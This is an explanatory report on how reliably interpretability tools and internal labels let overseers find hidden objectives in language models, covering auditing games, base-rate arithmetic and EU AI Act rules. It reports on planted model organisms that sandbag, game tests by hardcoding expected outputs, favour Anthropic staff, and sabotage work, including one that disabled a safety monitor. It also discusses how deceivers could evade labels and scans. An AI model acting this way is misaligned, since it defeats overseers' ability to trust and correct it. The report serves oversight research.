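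The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
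|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Model continues a plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Agent chooses the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

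The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, by getting the model to write something other than a normal answer. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less resistant models. No tool that used the internals helped with this behaviour.

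Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such "white-box" tools. One was a list of labelled SAE features. Another was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation. A third was the logit lens, which turns activations from partway through the model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The other two were forms of steering, including the honesty steering in the table.

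On the less resistant models that had learned from documents, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the more resistant models, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. This may be partly because the SAE and its labels came from the ordinary Llama model, and so may have had no feature for a behaviour added later.

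The labels were still useful in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's active features included AI governance and criticism of government systems, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

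The percentages are hit rates under generous scoring, since the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still be counted as successful. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the tests don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output separately, for instance by giving it to a language model and asking for ten guesses. Tools that produced good evidence in these tests often failed to improve the agent's investigations. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

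The first is that the agent didn't use its tools enough, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue a plain text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper model made such a difference because it wrote many varied prompts without the agent having to think of them.

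The second reason is that misleading results distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. When the agent read summaries of automated tests, it questioned the model only about a third as often as when it had chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. On the easiest models to audit, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

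The third reason, and the most important for anyone reading labels, is that it is much easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results and nothing else. The SAE showed a clearly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. The same thing happened without labels when summaries of another model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm and the agent took this for flattery.

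An overseer can use an accurate label to decide where to look, but she still has to think of the right question. The crowdworkers who picked image triggers from a list of eight had an easier task because they didn't have to do this.

### Games with human auditors

Human auditors may be better than agents at some parts of auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so it warns against drawing confident conclusions about which tools would help people. Two later games had human players.

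In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, three or four people examined five models, two sandbagging and three sound. The auditors had 160 person-hours and studied the models' activations without SAEs. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three sound models, so they judged only one of the five correctly. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they got two of the five right.

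The opposing team had given the sound models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. These habits misled some of the auditors' deception probes, which are classifiers meant to detect deception. Such a probe is in effect a direction labelled "deception", so the game included a deliberate and partly successful attempt to make an internal label misleading. However, the auditors' wrong verdicts came mainly from reading transcripts and trying different prompts, where the habits also looked suspicious. The probes had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

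The auditor did much better in the other game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One experienced researcher reviewed the results and judged all five models correctly within two hours.

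The researcher would have done worse if he had relied on the agent's conclusions, which exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Here too, the agent had evidence that it didn't use. It had flagged the other two's sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

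However, the evidence was in the conversations, so the result shows nothing about internal labels. Also, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and another disabled a safety monitor it was supposed to fix.

### Planted objectives and natural ones

Planted objectives, like planted image triggers, may be easier to find than natural faults. They tend to make the model represent things unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. For example, a description that mentions reward models is an obvious clue when the user has asked for an omelette recipe.

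In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one set of features on four reference models, use it to reconstruct a new model's activations, and train a second set on whatever is left over. Normal features should mostly end up in the first set and unusual ones in the second. In all six runs, across two models, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the second set. An ordinary SAE did not rank the objective first on the one model where they compared the two methods. But the objectives included promoting an invented dessert brand and the Flying Spaghetti Monster, both highly unusual objectives. They also tested only whether the feature was there, not whether an investigator would have understood it.

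Problems that arise naturally may leave no such clue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, a Google model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. An AI predictor read the original conversation and judged whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies.

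The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This task differed from finding a hidden objective, because the predictor only had to judge a proposed cause. But an overseer who wants to know why a model did something needs the connection between cause and behaviour.

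NLAs have helped diagnose at least one problem that arose naturally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause, and those in three other published NLA cases, from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing may have been easier than it would have been during the original investigations, because the people who wrote the behaviour descriptions already knew the causes.

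How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well tools can find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small models with planted behaviours. The logit lens revealed the behaviour more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Careless training can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, or better, since training on invented documents may leave obvious traces in the activations. So AuditBench's success rates can't be taken as estimates for models whose faults arose naturally.

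The audited models and most of the agents that investigated them are also much weaker than today's best models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, argues that a model should struggle to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent that uses many tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise expect that better agents may need less help with their tools. But a more capable model may also be better at hiding an objective, and none of these games matched a current frontier model against an equally capable auditor.

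## How far can an overseer rely on internal labels?

An overseer can use internal labels to decide where to look for problems, but at present she can't use them to conclude that a model has none. If false labels are rare, most of her warnings will be false alarms, and she can't infer much from a lack of warnings unless she catches nearly every false label.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of right ones. If a reviewer flagged false and true labels at those rates, and 1 label in 100 were false, then among 10,000 labels she would flag 33 of the 100 false ones and 495 of the 9,900 true ones. Only about 6% of her flags would be correct.

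Five reviewers who work independently can do better, depending on how many of them have to flag a label before it counts.

| Who has to flag a label | False labels caught | True labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 33% | 5% | 6% |
| Any one of five | 86.5% | 22.6% | 4% |
| At least two of five | 53% | 2.3% | 19% |
| At least three of five | 20% | 0.1% | 64% |

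If the group investigates a label after a single flag, it catches most false labels but also investigates more than a fifth of the true ones. If it requires three flags, most of the labels it investigates are false, but it misses four out of five false labels.

These rates come from a model's natural errors, which people could check against a photograph, so they only illustrate the problem. Reviewers who read the same misleading explanation also don't make independent errors. Suppose a deceiver makes 60% of the false labels so convincing that nobody questions them, and each reviewer catches 82.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 33% overall, but five together catch only 40%, and adding more reviewers wouldn't help because they would miss the same 60%.

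Reviewers can't read every label. Researchers often inspect only about a hundred of a sparse autoencoder's features by hand, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues. If 1 label in 100 is false, a random sample of a hundred will contain no false labels 37% of the time.

### Leads and clearance

An overseer can treat a worrying label as a reason to investigate, and if the label is wrong, she loses some time. She can also approve a model because she found nothing worrying in its labels, but if that approval is a mistake, a dangerous model goes into use.

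An overseer needs a much better tool to clear a model. Suppose 1 in 20 models has a hidden objective, and a tool wrongly flags 5% of the models that don't.

| Share of hidden objectives the tool finds | Chance of a hidden objective after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 49% | 0.6% |

The 13% is roughly how often an AI agent with an NLA found the secret motive in Anthropic's auditing game. The false alarm rate is an assumption, because that game included no sound models. With the weaker tool, a warning raises the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to 12%, which is a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing barely changes the chance. Ten independent attempts would find 75% of hidden objectives, but they would also flag 40% of sound models, and a model with no warnings would still have a 2.1% chance of a hidden objective.

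Even the 0.6% for the better tool assumes that the tool works as well on the model under review as it did in tests. Those tests use objectives that researchers thought to plant, and usually nobody has tried to hide them from the tool. A deceiver who knows the tool would choose something from the 10% it misses. Clearing a model is also harder than finding a useful lead, because it requires being right about not just one feature but all of them, including those nobody has labelled.

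### The case for a "brain scan"

The most ambitious hopes for interpretability involve using it to clear models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception, and compares testing for deception this way to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within 5 to 10 years.

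Amodei did not think such a scan existed in 2025. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, they had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

He compares the scan to an MRI that a doctor repeats after each treatment. But unlike a tumour, a model might change in response to what the scan can detect. If a company keeps retraining a model until its scan is clean, it may remove the problem or end up with a version that the scan can't detect. A clean scan after this retraining is therefore weaker evidence than a clean first scan would have been.

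In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that faking internal processes seems much harder than faking good behaviour, but argues that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Even if a model can't disguise its activations, the tools that read them make errors. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent, because researchers may have missed it.

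One reader commented that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. The proposal would solve the problem if it worked, but nobody has come close to understanding a model that well.

Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will achieve this for AI far more capable than people. He is less sure what might happen if many AI researchers worked on the problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he didn't expect anything else to guarantee that an AI isn't deceptive either. He still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards, since it may catch problems that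 other methods miss.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a more optimistic view of how readable models are. His working hypothesis is that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

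If this holds for language models, an overseer could avoid a sparse autoencoder's errors by reading the model's own neurons, but she would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Developers can also tamper with the evidence about neurons, as Nanfack and colleagues did when they made goldfish pictures dominate a layer's top-activating examples.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons were useful for safety work. Neurons chosen partly by their automated descriptions usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. Comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, although an outside auditor may not have the original.

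They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models did worse on a test of that knowledge, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a strong argument for looking inside models, because an overseer who relied on the test scores would have been wrongly reassured. Finding the knowledge in a model's neurons gives her a reason to withhold approval, but it doesn't follow that she could approve a model whose neurons looked harmless.

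### If written reasoning becomes less useful

Overseers may have to rely more on internal labels, however unreliable they are. In 2025, Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to catch problems, but a commenter objected that the models we most need to control might reason in ways we can't observe.

Recent models have moved somewhat in that direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team considers it increasingly urgent to develop monitoring that reads activations directly.

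Another comment on Nanda's post raises a doubt about studies in which talking to a model works better than reading its internals, as it did in AuditBench. Companies put much more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. A real model's answers may therefore be less revealing than a test model's, and its internals may be more useful by comparison. This is plausible, but even if internals are the better evidence, both kinds could still be too weak to clear a model.

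The two companies' teams now also have more similar priorities. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey says it now concentrates more on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of particular incidents. Nanda's team describes a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, where steering the activations worked better than more complex methods.

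### How Anthropic has used labels before releasing models

When auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview for their system cards, Anthropic's reports on its tests of each model, researchers mostly used internal labels as leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLA descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking these with other methods, which may require more resources.

The researchers did this with the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages. One question it answered in Russian mentioned vodka, so the word itself might have caused the switch. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and found that the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other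 foreign languages. Once they had found the faulty training data, they no longer had to rely on the descriptions.

Labels can also affect how much trust a company puts in its other tests. If a model behaves well in a safety test and the NLA's descriptions show no sign that it suspected a test, the good behaviour looks more genuine. This is closer to clearance, because the overseer is relying on a label's absence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed 97% of the time with the program that checked them for suspicion. This shows that the program read the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions captured every suspicion the model had.

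An outside reviewer may have even less to go on. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

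The review covered Anthropic's whole case, and internal labels could be only part of that. It shows that a reviewer can agree that a model is probably safe to use without accepting that anyone has shown its motives are good.

### Four ways to check a label

An overseer who finds a worrying or surprisingly reassuring label can check it in several ways, which work against different deceivers.

| Check | Who it works against | Who could still get past it | Main cost |
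|---|---|---|---|
| Label the model with data the developer doesn't control | Someone who doctors the examples behind a label | A developer who alters the model | Collecting data and getting access to activations |
| Change the activation and watch what the model does | A developer who makes a part's top examples misleading | Someone who spreads a behaviour over many parts | Many runs for each label |
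| Try new inputs | Someone who fits a label to a few known cases | Someone who plants a rare trigger | Little per input, but rare failures need many inputs |
| Use a second method | Someone who tampers with one method | Someone who prepares for both | Expert time, and sometimes access to training data |

Independent data would protect an auditor from the attacks in which researchers falsified labels by altering pictures of stripes or the pictures used to probe the model. She would still need the developer's cooperation to access the model's activations, and her data would have to cover the problem. A label for race won't appear if none of her examples vary by race.

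**Changing a feature's activation** tests what the feature does, which its top examples may not show. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work in which even confident descriptions of neurons were poor guides to their effects. They also show that a single test can mislead, and recommend trying several strengths, changing related features together, and comparing the results with equally large changes in random directions.

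Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impossible. One autoencoder had about 32,000 features, which can form more than 5 trillion sets of three. Researchers must also check that changing features hasn't broken the model. Some of the altered text passed standard checks for repetition even though its vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

A label can be right even if it fails a test. An NLA description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse and altered the activation to match, the rhyme changed only about half the time. The plan may have been spread over several words or had more influence at another layer.

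**New inputs** are the easiest check to run, and an overseer can often choose ones that distinguish between two explanations, as the researchers did with champagne. Random inputs can reveal common errors. If a label is wrong for 1 input in 100, 300 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. But if a trigger occurs in one input in a million, the chance is only 0.03%. A misleading explanation may also hold up well on new cases, as Aïvodji and colleagues found with their laundered explanations.

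A second method helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. For a suspicious rule list, an auditor could use FRAUD-Detect to compare the list's errors between groups. For a label inside a language model, she could question the model or search its training data. Kim, Lee and colleagues warn that two language models may agree on a label because they share biases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation.

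None of these checks is designed for a model that produces misleading activations by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a related problem, in which the two halves of an NLA communicate through a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they probably depended mainly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. But the test doesn't show whether the model under study could learn to produce activations that get reassuring descriptions.

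### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people who oversee AI several duties and powers, but doesn't require anyone to read a model's internal labels. Its human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and the courts.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools, but sets no minimum for how often an overseer using them should catch a problem. It also says overseers should be aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not be enough, because in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, warning people about possible flaws didn't help them tell a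 flawed model from a sound one when they had no explanation.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person independently rejected 33% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones, the pair would stop 55% of wrong matches and about 10% of right ones. These rates come from the sparrows, so they don't measure how well people compare faces.

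Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't specify how closely the explanation must match the model's internal calculations. A lender could therefore give a clear explanation that leaves out what its model used, and the applicant would have little chance of noticing.

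Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't prescribe interpretability. In 2025, Amodei opposed making scans compulsory because it wasn't yet clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Article 92 may matter more to an outside auditor, because it lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If those experts also had access to the activations, they could label the model using their own data.
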